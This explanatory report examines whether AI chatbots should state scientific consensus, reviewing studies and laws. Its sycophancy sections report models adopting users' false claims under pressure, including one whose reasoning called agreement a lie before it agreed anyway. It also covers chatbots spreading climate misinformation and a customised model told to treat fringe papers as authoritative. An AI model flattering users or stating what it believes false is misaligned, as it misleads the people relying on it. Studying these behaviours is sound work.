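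*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile. The researchers asked eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, questions about general science, civics and medicine, then pushed a wrong answer three times. On facts that a single lookup could check, the models ended up adopting the wrong answer in only 1.3% of conversations.

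Yang and colleagues think the main influence on whether a model accepts a user's false claim is how hard the claim is to check. In their tests with logic puzzles, models adopted the user's wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. Most of these concessions came from models that could not reliably solve the puzzle. On the harder puzzles, models conceded in 35.5% of conversations when they could not solve the puzzle and in 3.5% when they could. Two of the models never conceded on a puzzle when the researchers let them reason at length before answering.

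This suggests an explanation for the UNESCO result, although that study didn't test it. A model may repeat the right answer about carbon dioxide because it is common in its training text, without being able to work out why a particular objection fails. The low scores for judging evidence fit this explanation. The two studies also agree on timing, with 84% of concessions in the tests by Yang and colleagues first appearing after the first push. In the same tests, appeals to authority, popularity or emotion worked no better than plain repetition.

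Models are more likely to endorse a false claim when users keep arguing for it. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an AI system played a person who was confident in a false belief and made a new argument for it at every turn, for up to 25 turns. One such belief was that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. Four commercial models stated the false claim as true in 25 to 51% of cases within five turns and in 65 to 97% within 25. In 2 to 8% of these cases, the model had not given the correct answer to begin with.

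| Test | Models | How the user pushed | What counted as giving way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO and UCL | 15 leading models | Disagreement, then claimed expertise and invented evidence | A correct climate answer became wrong | Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 points |
| Cheon, main test | 3 small open models | One sceptical remark with the question | More hedging or false balance, less assertion | No retreat on climate |
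| Yang and colleagues, simple facts | 8 recent models | The same wrong answer three times | The model adopted it by the last turn | 1.3% of conversations |
| Tang and colleagues, false beliefs | 4 commercial models | Up to 25 improvised arguments | The model stated the false claim as true | 65 to 97% of cases |

Models sometimes give in to a user even when their own reasoning contains the correct position. Tang and colleagues read the reasoning that some models write before they reply, looking at the turns where the models gave in. The correct position was still in the reasoning in 50 to 89% of the turns they analysed, depending on the model. In the conversation about traffic lights, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. So more reasoning can help a model find the right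 answer without ensuring that it gives that answer to a user who keeps objecting.

Which model looks weak also depends on how the user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who only disputed the answer. They found almost no relationship between how the models ranked under the two kinds of objection. GPT-5 mini changed its answer far more often when a user stated an opinion, but only slightly more often when a user disputed the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was swayed more easily by a dispute, and Claude Opus 5 was hardly swayed by either. The questions were moral ones, so the results are weak evidence about climate science, but they are a reason not to rank chatbots by a single sycophancy score.

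Huang and Zhang also point out that counting changed answers doesn't distinguish between correcting a mistake and giving in to pressure. On arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A chatbot that never changed its answers would do well in the UNESCO test, but it would also have kept telling Barry Marshall that acid causes ulcers, even after he found evidence that bacteria cause most of them.

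OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since most of these tests, and those models may be less sycophantic. But the tests cover systems that people were using in 2026, and their results are better evidence than the accuracy of a model's first answer.

### Grok

The departures from consensus described so far were accidents of training, but a developer can also cause them on purpose. The best-known case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked it whether climate change was an urgent threat to the planet. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, Grok acknowledged the findings of US science agencies and then set them against the claims of people who play down the risk. When a reporter asked the same question, Grok replied that the urgency "depends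 on perspective, geography, and timeframe", while ChatGPT and Gemini both answered yes.

The question was a poor test of the science because "urgent" is partly a value judgement. Gemini replied that the scientific consensus was that climate change is an urgent threat, which attributes to scientists a judgement about priorities as well as their findings. Many scientists would accept Grok's remark that the planet would endure and that people and other species faced the most immediate risks.

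Théo Alves Da Costa, an AI engineer who runs the French nonprofit Data for Good, found that Grok made misleading claims roughly 10% of the time and that no other major model did so. The claims included old arguments about solar cycles and conspiracy theories about the IPCC. Grok told a reporter that xAI had made it more "politically neutral", which could amplify climate scepticism. But a chatbot's account of its own training is unreliable, and xAI did not comment.

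By that November, Hausfather described Grok as surprisingly consistent in giving accurate answers on climate change, vaccines and evolution, often to users on X who had hoped for different ones. In the 2026 tests by Yang and colleagues, Grok 4.3 almost never gave up a simple fact, and it endorsed a user's view on a contested policy in only 0.4% of conversations, compared with 51.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. These results don't measure how often Grok now makes misleading claims about the climate, but Grok does not appear to have abandoned the mainstream.

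In 2025 xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok was soon calling itself "MechaHitler". Hausfather draws two possible lessons from this. Developers can easily change what a model says, but precise changes may be difficult, because a model learns from text in which one kind of provocation appears alongside others. Hausfather expects the most powerful models to remain mainstream, since few large companies want to be associated with such output, but also expects weaker, slanted models to attract people who are looking for a slant.

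### An encyclopedia that accepts the consensus and undercuts it

xAI launched an online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, in October 2025. Grok writes and revises the articles and chooses the citations, while readers can only suggest corrections, as *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a comparison from Cornell Tech, found that much of the text derives from Wikipedia but that the two sites cite very different sources.

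*Musk version of Wikipedia takes different tack on climate* (Waldman, 2025) reports that Grokipedia accepts that burning fossil fuels is the root cause of global warming but gives contrarian views a platform. *COP LOOK LISTEN ISSUE 09* (2025), a newsletter from CAAD, a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation, accuses Grokipedia of citing NASA and the IPCC to establish its credibility before introducing doubt. CAAD is not neutral, and a fair account of a scientific question can include criticism. But its description shows how an article could state the consensus, as a reporting rule requires, and still leave readers thinking that scientists are divided.

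Grokipedia's treatment of vaccine policy raises a similar difficulty. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced every member of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. One version of the site's article on Kennedy gave the purpose as "to eliminate pharmaceutical financial ties and prioritize safety data". That presents Kennedy's account of the decision as fact and omits the objection that several of the new members were known for their hostility to vaccines. Nothing in the passage contradicts the science, so even a rule that prohibited contradicting scientific consensus would allow it.

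### Health questions designed to trip chatbots up

The evidence on vaccines is more reassuring. In February 2025 Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Two experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). But The Star's *Don't believe everything chatbots tell you* (2026) reports that the chatbots did better on vaccines and cancer than on the other topics, which were stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

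That order roughly fits Hausfather's argument. Doctors and health agencies have written a great deal about vaccines, while much of the writing about diets and sports supplements comes from people with something to sell. Open-ended questions also drew much worse replies than questions with a fixed set of answers. They produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic replies, presumably because a longer answer leaves more room for error.

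BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* explains that the researchers wrote the questions to "strain" the models towards misinformation, so ordinary users would not get bad answers half the time. Grok had the highest share of problematic answers at 58%, followed by ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%, according to ScienceAlert, but the overall quality of the five models' answers did not differ significantly. Developers have since replaced all these models.

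### Ten papers and some instructions

The person who sets up a model can override its training to get different answers. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two topics in physics: gravitational waves, which are ripples in space first detected in 2015, and the fine structure constant, a number that governs the strength of electromagnetism and that no theory yet explains. For each topic, two physicists chose ten papers from viXra, a website for work outside the mainstream. The team loaded the papers into a customised version of ChatGPT and told it to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream research and not to give references that led back to viXra.

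The physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on every question, and the customised version never scored more than 2. The customised version agreed that detectors had picked up real signals but denied that these were ripples in spacetime. On the fine structure constant, it presented several formulas that supposedly explain its value. The non-physicist authors could not tell the good answers from the bad ones without help.

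Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and nobody had to retrain the model. Anyone with an ordinary subscription and a collection of anti-vaccine papers could presumably try the same thing, although Collins and colleagues tested only eleven questions, none about vaccines or the climate. They also warn that a shift in what people write online could change the answers without deliberate interference. Hausfather's mechanism implies the same, since a model that reflects most of its training text will also reflect changes in that text.

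Even the unmodified models had trouble when a question contained an unusual false premise, for which they had no stock answer to repeat. The team asked several of them to write up an invented discovery, the merger of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses with a neutron star of ten. Only one or two pointed out that a neutron star cannot be that heavy, and none that the detector could not have identified such a system.

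### What a rule would add

An assertion rule would add very little for direct questions in English about whether humans are warming the planet or vaccines cause autism, because training already produces the answers it would require. The best models still get a few per cent of textbook questions wrong, but these are mistakes, and a rule would not give developers a way to fix them.

A rule could help more where users disagree. Developers have a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy because users like it, and a rule could give them a reason to reduce it. The differences between models suggest that training can reduce it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, when users pressed for an exact figure that nobody could know, Gemini 3 Flash gave one in 35.6% of conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.5 never did.

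But the easiest way to satisfy an assertion rule would be to train a model to repeat the approved answer whatever the user says. It would then resist a good objection as firmly as a bad one. An evidence rule would need a harder test, in which some users are right and the model has to yield only to them. A reporting rule requires less and is easier to check. A chatbot could tell a persistent sceptic that the objection was interesting, or even admit that it had no answer, as long as it kept saying that climate scientists overwhelmingly disagree.

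A voluntary rule would not prevent deliberate departures from the consensus, because a developer who adopts it probably has a mainstream model already, and one who wants an alternative to the mainstream will not adopt it. A rule that applied only to developers would also not reach someone who spends ten hours choosing papers for a customised chatbot, unless it required developers to stop customers from overriding the consensus. That requirement would bind every business that rents the model, including one that sells debate practice.

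## What do developers and governments now require AI systems to say?

The largest AI developers publish some account of how their models should handle disputed questions, and the United States, the European Union and China have written rules that touch on accuracy. Most of these documents come closer to requiring AI systems to follow the evidence than to requiring them to follow scientific consensus. Most developers also let customers change how the models handle disputed questions by default.

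### OpenAI's Model Spec

The most detailed set of instructions is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models to answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, with evidence-based information from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally explain the context without taking a side. Where no valid opposing view exists, it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality", but not try to persuade the user.

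"Scientific support" could mean support from scientists or support from evidence. The two agree on vaccines and autism, but they had begun to diverge on stomach ulcers in the mid-1980s. OpenAI includes both meanings, telling the model to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". That is roughly an evidence rule, although OpenAI doesn't say how much weight acceptance should get. It also asks the model to express doubt in ordinary words and to avoid percentages unless someone requests them. Most people probably prefer this, but "I think" could mean 55% or 95%, which makes it hard to check the model's calibration, or how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

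OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule, only an explicit request can override a "user-level" default, and a hint is enough to override a "guideline". The instruction to be objective is a user-level default, so a parent who only sounds suspicious of vaccines should get the same facts as anyone else. OpenAI also says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A student who asks for a speech arguing that vaccines cause autism should probably get one, since OpenAI wants the model to argue for positions across the spectrum on request. One of its examples is an argument that Stalin was a good leader.

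Businesses that build products on the model can change the default too. In another of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. An anti-vaccine group could presumably write a similar instruction. The ban on lying is also a user-level default, so a business can lift it, although OpenAI warns that misleading people with its models may break its usage policies.

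OpenAI holds ChatGPT to a stricter standard than its business customers' products. It promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but only encourages business customers to offer the same. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits OpenAI never to use its own system prompts to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend, and kept objectivity as the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy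 and practice. An earlier revision, dated August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "Why do vaccines cause autism?"

All this describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80s for OpenAI's later GPT-5 models. Other companies have the same problem. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers and found gaps of up to 20% between published specifications and behaviour. These figures cover instructions of every kind, so they don't show how often a model gets the science wrong.

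### Claude's constitution

Anthropic uses its equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in training. The company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules do not cover every situation. It reserves firm rules for cases where mistakes would be severe, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where people would exploit the lack of a commitment. Its absolute prohibitions cover things like helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, and none of them concerns scientific claims.

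Anthropic asks Claude to be factually accurate on politically sensitive topics, and to present several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Claude should therefore present more than one side on whether to tax carbon, but not on whether humans are warming the planet.

Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when that conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. This is almost exactly an evidence rule. It would let Claude contradict the CDC's current page on autism, and would have let an earlier model contradict the WHO on airborne COVID-19 in March 2020. It would also let Claude mistakenly contradict an official body that was right.

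Businesses can change Claude's political defaults within limits. Anthropic doesn't count persuasive writing or role-play as lying if the user has asked for it, so Claude, too, would write the student's debate speech. But Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI about honesty towards the people Claude talks to, which a business cannot switch off. The anti-vaccine group could have Claude draft its leaflets, subject to Anthropic's usage policy, but Claude should not tell a parent in its own voice something it believes to be false.

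### What the even-handedness tests measure

Anthropic also publishes tests of whether its models treat political opponents alike. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair asked for the same thing from opposite political sides, for example by asking about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A model scored lower on even-handedness if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

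Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic was grading its own products, but when it repeated the grading with GPT-5, the two graders agreed on 92% of the pairs they compared. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view most often, in 46% of its answers.

The grader compared the depth, helpfulness and strength of evidence in each pair of answers but did not check whether the evidence was true, so the 95% score does not measure accuracy. Two essays with equally impressive invented statistics could get full marks. If researchers applied the method to vaccines and autism, a truthful model should score badly because it would give much stronger evidence for one side, and a high score would be a sign of false balance. This matters less for the topics Anthropic chose, since most arguments about healthcare policy involve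 values as well as facts.

The test also covers mainly American politics. It grades only one reply to one short request, so it would not show whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, as some models tend to do.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google comes closest to a consensus rule. Under its published guidelines, the Gemini app should not produce false information that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. One example is medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus. The guideline prohibits such information but mentions consensus only for medicine. It would cover a claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, but probably not a claim that the sun is causing global warming, which is unlikely to harm the person who reads it. Google also allows exceptions for educational and artistic uses, so Gemini might still write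 a monologue for a novelist's anti-vaccine character.

An internal Meta document, by contrast, allowed the company's chatbots to make false claims. Reuters published parts of it in August 2025, and Meta confirmed that it was authentic. In one example, a chatbot could claim that people typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. The document described this as obviously incorrect but permitted it because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Meta's public statements have focused more on balance. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that it wanted the model to articulate both sides of contentious issues and to refuse fewer political questions, but Llama 4 later came last in Anthropic's test of even-handedness.

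xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the chatbot had started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. One of the published versions told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". That July, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased.

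These instructions resemble a rule of evidence that gives expert agreement less weight than usual. It is reasonable to tell a model not to defer blindly, but a model cannot run its own trials, so if it discounts mainstream sources it has to rely on other sources, many of which are less reliable. Publishing such instructions at least lets outsiders see them, and a company can change a prompt in an afternoon.

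| Developer | Closest rule for factual questions | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evidence | Users and businesses, if they ask explicitly |
| Anthropic | Evidence, with several views where there is no consensus | Businesses, but not the requirement of honesty |
| Google | Prohibition, for harmful medical claims | Google, which allows for educational and artistic uses |
| Meta | None in the internal document from 2025 | Meta |
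| xAI | Evidence, with less trust in mainstream sources | xAI, by editing the prompt |

### The US government as a customer

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

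The order's definition of truth-seeking is a rule about evidence. It refers to scientific inquiry, which is a method, and does not mention what scientists have concluded. A vendor whose model said that vaccines do not cause autism could cite the studies in its defense, even though the CDC now says that statement is not evidence-based. An official who disliked the answer could reply that the information was "contradictory", and the order doesn't settle which of them would be right.

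In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that requires agencies to write the two conditions into their contracts. It gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. At a minimum, a vendor must supply its acceptable-use policy, instructions for users, a way for users to report answers that break the conditions, and a summary of the model's training, risks and limits. Agencies can ask for more, such as results from tests for bias. In practice, the guidance mostly requires vendors to document what they have done. It doesn't list facts that a model must get right or set a pass mark for truthfulness.

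The government has not applied the first condition very strictly. In August 2025 a coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen urged the budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that its record of false and racist answers violated the president's order. The next month the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents each.

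In March 2026 the same agency proposed a standard contract clause for AI. The draft repeated the neutrality condition and would also have barred a vendor's model from refusing work because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. On its face, that would have stopped vendors from selling the government a model with a prohibition rule, so an agency that wanted to study anti-vaccine leaflets could have had the model write some.

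### Could American law require it of everyone?

A government that buys a chatbot for its own staff can specify what it wants, like any other customer. But in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require health organisations to adopt a policy against prostitution in order to receive AIDS funding, because the condition controlled what they said outside the funded programme. By the same reasoning, the US government could probably ask for a federal version of ChatGPT that reports the scientific consensus, but could not demand that OpenAI change the version it sells to the public.

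A law that applied to every chatbot would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits what governments can make people say as well as what they can forbid. The Supreme Court held in 1943 that schools could not make children salute the flag, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no official "can prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or other matters of opinion. Developers have the same protection only if a chatbot's answers are speech, and the courts have not settled that. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said, in a case about a teenager's suicide, that she was not yet prepared to hold that they were. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about what to display as expression, although Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether this would still hold if an AI system made the choices without people deciding what it should favour.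 Documents such as the Model Spec may help developers claim protection, since they record people's decisions about how a model should answer.

If AI systems' answers count as speech, a rule requiring them to state the scientific consensus compels speech, and a rule forbidding them to contradict it bans speech because of the view it expresses. U.S. courts almost never allow bans of that kind. The First Amendment has no general exception for falsehoods, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals.

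A reporting rule has a better chance in court, because courts are more lenient when a state makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. That standard comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. It has the same weakness as Rawls's condition that science be "not controversial", since someone has to decide whose disagreement counts. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a requirement that pregnancy clinics give notice of state-funded abortions, partly because abortion is so controversial.

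Disagreement among scientists also makes a required statement harder to defend in court. California required a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate after the WHO's cancer agency classed it as a probable cause of cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency and several other regulators disagreed. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the state could not compel the warning, because the claim was controversial. A required statement that measles vaccination does not cause autism would be much easier to defend, although opponents could now cite the CDC against it.

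One American law has used the words "scientific consensus". In 2022 California made it unprofessional conduct for doctors to give patients COVID misinformation, which it defined as false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus" and contrary to the standard of care. One federal judge declined to block the law, but in January 2023 another blocked it, finding it too vague. He asked who determines whether a consensus exists, how much agreement it requires, and which sources a doctor should consult. The state repealed the law later that year. Under a similar law for chatbots, a developer would have to answer the same questions for every subject its users might raise.

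The Supreme Court has since made it harder to rely on professional agreement. Colorado banned therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity and defended the ban by citing medical bodies' consensus that such therapy is harmful. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine justices held that the law discriminated by viewpoint when applied to a counsellor who only talked with her clients, and they sent the case back for stricter review.

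The rule most likely to survive in the United States would therefore be narrow, such as a requirement that products sold for medical advice carry a short, well-established statement. The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, so Google is free to keep its rule on medical consensus and xAI is free not to have one.

### What European law asks about accuracy

European governments have more room to regulate speech, but the EU has not required chatbots to follow scientific consensus either. Its AI Act will require an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. In the Act, accuracy means how well a system does its intended job. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk just because people ask it about vaccines. Developers of the most powerful general models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The accompanying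 code of practice lists manipulation among those risks, but a wrong answer about the climate is not manipulation.

The EU's data protection law requires accuracy, but only for information about people. In 2025 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, filed a complaint after ChatGPT falsely told him that he had murdered two of his children. He could invoke a legal right to accurate personal data, but someone who receives a false account of what causes autism has no similar right.

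Liability for bad advice is also limited. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A new EU liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's false answer is a defect in the software or just bad information, like the newspaper's advice.

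### China's "scientific common sense"

China has gone further than either. In April 2023, its internet regulator proposed rules requiring everything a generative AI system produced to be "true and accurate", a standard no developer could have met. The final rules, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, and to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that undermines state power or national unity.

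Under a 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard in 2025, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test their models, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Most of the 31 risks in the standard concern politics, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and other people's rights. But for services such as medical information and psychological counselling, the risks also include content that seriously conflicts with "scientific common sense or mainstream understanding".

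China's standard is the closest any large government now comes to a binding consensus rule. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators expect companies to meet it before they offer a chatbot to the public. It applies only to sensitive services and only to serious conflicts with "mainstream understanding", which is a vaguer term than scientific consensus. It is also part of a system whose main purpose is political control, so where the government has an official position, a Chinese provider has good reason to follow that instead.

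Outside China, no major government requires AI systems to report, assert or avoid contradicting the scientific consensus. Among the five developers, only Google has such a rule, and only for medical claims that could do serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on rules about evidence, which they can change at any time. An American state could require more of the AI systems it buys for its own offices, but it would have great difficulty imposing that requirement on everyone else.

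## Does hearing the consensus from an AI system change people's minds?

A rule about what chatbots say can create a shared baseline only if people believe the answers. Someone who hears that 97% of climate scientists say humans are causing global warming may remember the number, decide that the scientists are biased and keep their old view. Psychologists have studied messages like this for more than a decade, and in the last few years they have run similar experiments with AI systems.

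### The gateway belief model

In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the *gateway belief model*, which treats people's estimate of expert agreement as a gateway to their other beliefs. For climate change it has three steps:

1. Someone learns that nearly all climate scientists agree, and raises their estimate of the agreement.
2. Because of the higher estimate, they become more confident that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and they worry more about it.
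3. Because of those beliefs, they support public action more.

If the model is right, opponents of a climate policy can weaken support for it just by persuading people that scientists are divided, without disputing any evidence.

Researchers can easily test whether a message produces each of these changes, but it is harder to show that one change causes the next. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some people read that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others read that 63% did. The researchers used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the change in belief was due to the change in perceived agreement. They assigned the messages at random but couldn't control who believed them, and people who readily accept the number may also readily accept the science, even if one doesn't cause the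 other.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) measured all three steps among 10,527 people. At the start, 72% underestimated the agreement among scientists, and the average estimate was 12 percentage points too low. One group then read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, while a control group read an unrelated message. The table gives the difference between the two groups as *d*, the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread of answers. The last column converts *d* into a ranking, assuming answers follow a bell curve, and would show 50% if the message had no effect.

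| What the researchers measured | *d* | Share of the control group below the average reader of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The effect on belief that humans cause climate change was roughly a fifth as large as the effect on perceived scientific agreement. The effect on support for action was roughly a fifth of that, so small that it could easily be zero. A third group also read that 88% of scientists call climate change a crisis, but this did not increase their worry or their support for action. Earlier reviews, mostly of American studies, found much the same pattern.

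The message may have a larger effect than these samples show. About two-thirds of the participants had a degree, and many probably accepted human-caused warming already, so their views had little room to change. They also read the message only once. Still, a reporting rule for climate questions would mostly teach people what scientists think. It would change their own views much less, and their votes even less.

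### Doctors' trust in COVID vaccines

A consensus message had a larger practical effect in the Czech Republic, where almost 90% of doctors trusted the COVID vaccines but much of the public thought doctors were split. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 9,650 doctors, followed by a trial with 2,101 other adults. In March 2021, half of these adults saw three charts showing how many doctors trusted the vaccines, how many had taken one or planned to (90%) and how many would recommend one to patients (95%).

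Two weeks later, people who had seen the charts estimated doctors' trust only about 5 percentage points higher than the control group did, although the average initial estimate had been 28 points too low. But from July to November, when every adult could get a vaccine, they were about 4 points more likely than the control group to be vaccinated. Between 70% and 75% of the control group were vaccinated by then, so the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by about 15%. To check people's answers, Bartoš and colleagues had a different survey company ask them again and requested details from their vaccination certificates.

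The effect lasted nine months, partly because a vaccination can't be undone, so a first dose still counts after the person has forgotten the charts. But the control group had months to catch up and didn't, and people who had seen the charts were also about 4 percentage points more likely to want a booster.

The consensus changed behaviour here but barely changed support for climate policy. One likely reason is that a person who trusts a vaccine can get it, whereas supporting a carbon tax also depends on who pays and how much they mind paying. The doctors had also said whether they would get vaccinated themselves, which is harder to dismiss than an opinion, and people saw the charts before most of them had to decide.

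Other vaccine studies give mixed results. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports research from December 2021, when vaccines had been widely available for months. People who thought that scientists agreed were more supportive of vaccination, but the researchers found no evidence that this belief caused their support. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* describes an American experiment in which a consensus message reduced belief in a link between vaccines and autism. The sample was fairly small and did not represent the American public.

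### Kahan's objection

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks consensus messaging is based on a mistaken view of why people reject science. Suppose a rancher lives in a conservative town where hardly anyone believes in human-caused warming. Being wrong about the climate does the rancher no harm, because one person's opinion does not change the weather or the law. But a rancher who starts to agree with environmentalists may lose friends and customers. Kahan argues that people in this position, without being stupid or dishonest, credit evidence that fits their group's view and dismiss evidence that does not.

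They can do the same with experts. In a 2011 experiment, Kahan and colleagues showed people a fictional scientist with excellent credentials. People were much more likely to call the scientist an expert if the stated view matched their own cultural outlook. On this account, the rancher hears the 97% figure as an attack from the other side, and citing it should push the two sides further apart.

In the 27-country trial, people who distrusted climate scientists raised their estimates of the scientific agreement more than people who trusted them, and people on the right raised theirs at least as much as people on the left. This is probably because distrustful and right-leaning people began with lower estimates and so had more to correct.

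This is good evidence against Kahan's prediction of a backlash, but the rest of his argument could still be right. The rancher can learn that 97% of climate scientists agree without agreeing with them himself, since estimating what scientists think doesn't commit him to a side. Answering an anonymous survey also doesn't put anyone's friendships at risk. Kahan would expect the small effect on beliefs and the near-zero effect on support for action if loyalty mattered most, but the result would be the same if people simply disliked carbon taxes.

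### From a sentence to a conversation

A chatbot can respond to the reasons a person gives for a belief, unlike a consensus message that is the same for everyone. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it using evidence that addressed those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs met emotional needs and were nearly immune to evidence.

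The method does not seem to depend on an established consensus. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) applies it to conspiracy theories about the shooting of Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024. The 472 believers talked to an AI system within about ten days of the shooting, before experts had had time to agree on much.

Researchers have since tried conversations about climate change. For *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, 1,947 people described their main reservation. The most common, given by only 15%, was that climate change has natural causes. Another 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem, and 8% worried about the economic cost of climate policies. Hearing about the 97% consensus would not address that worry about cost. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) reports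 that the conversations did reduce people's reservations.

The effects on committed sceptics are smaller than those on conspiracy theorists. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* reports two experiments in which sceptics held short conversations with ChatGPT. In the first, with 949 people, they became slightly less confident in their sceptical views and slightly more willing to act. In the second, with 333 people, support for climate policies also rose modestly. That is more than the consensus message produced in 27 countries, but the participants and questions were different.

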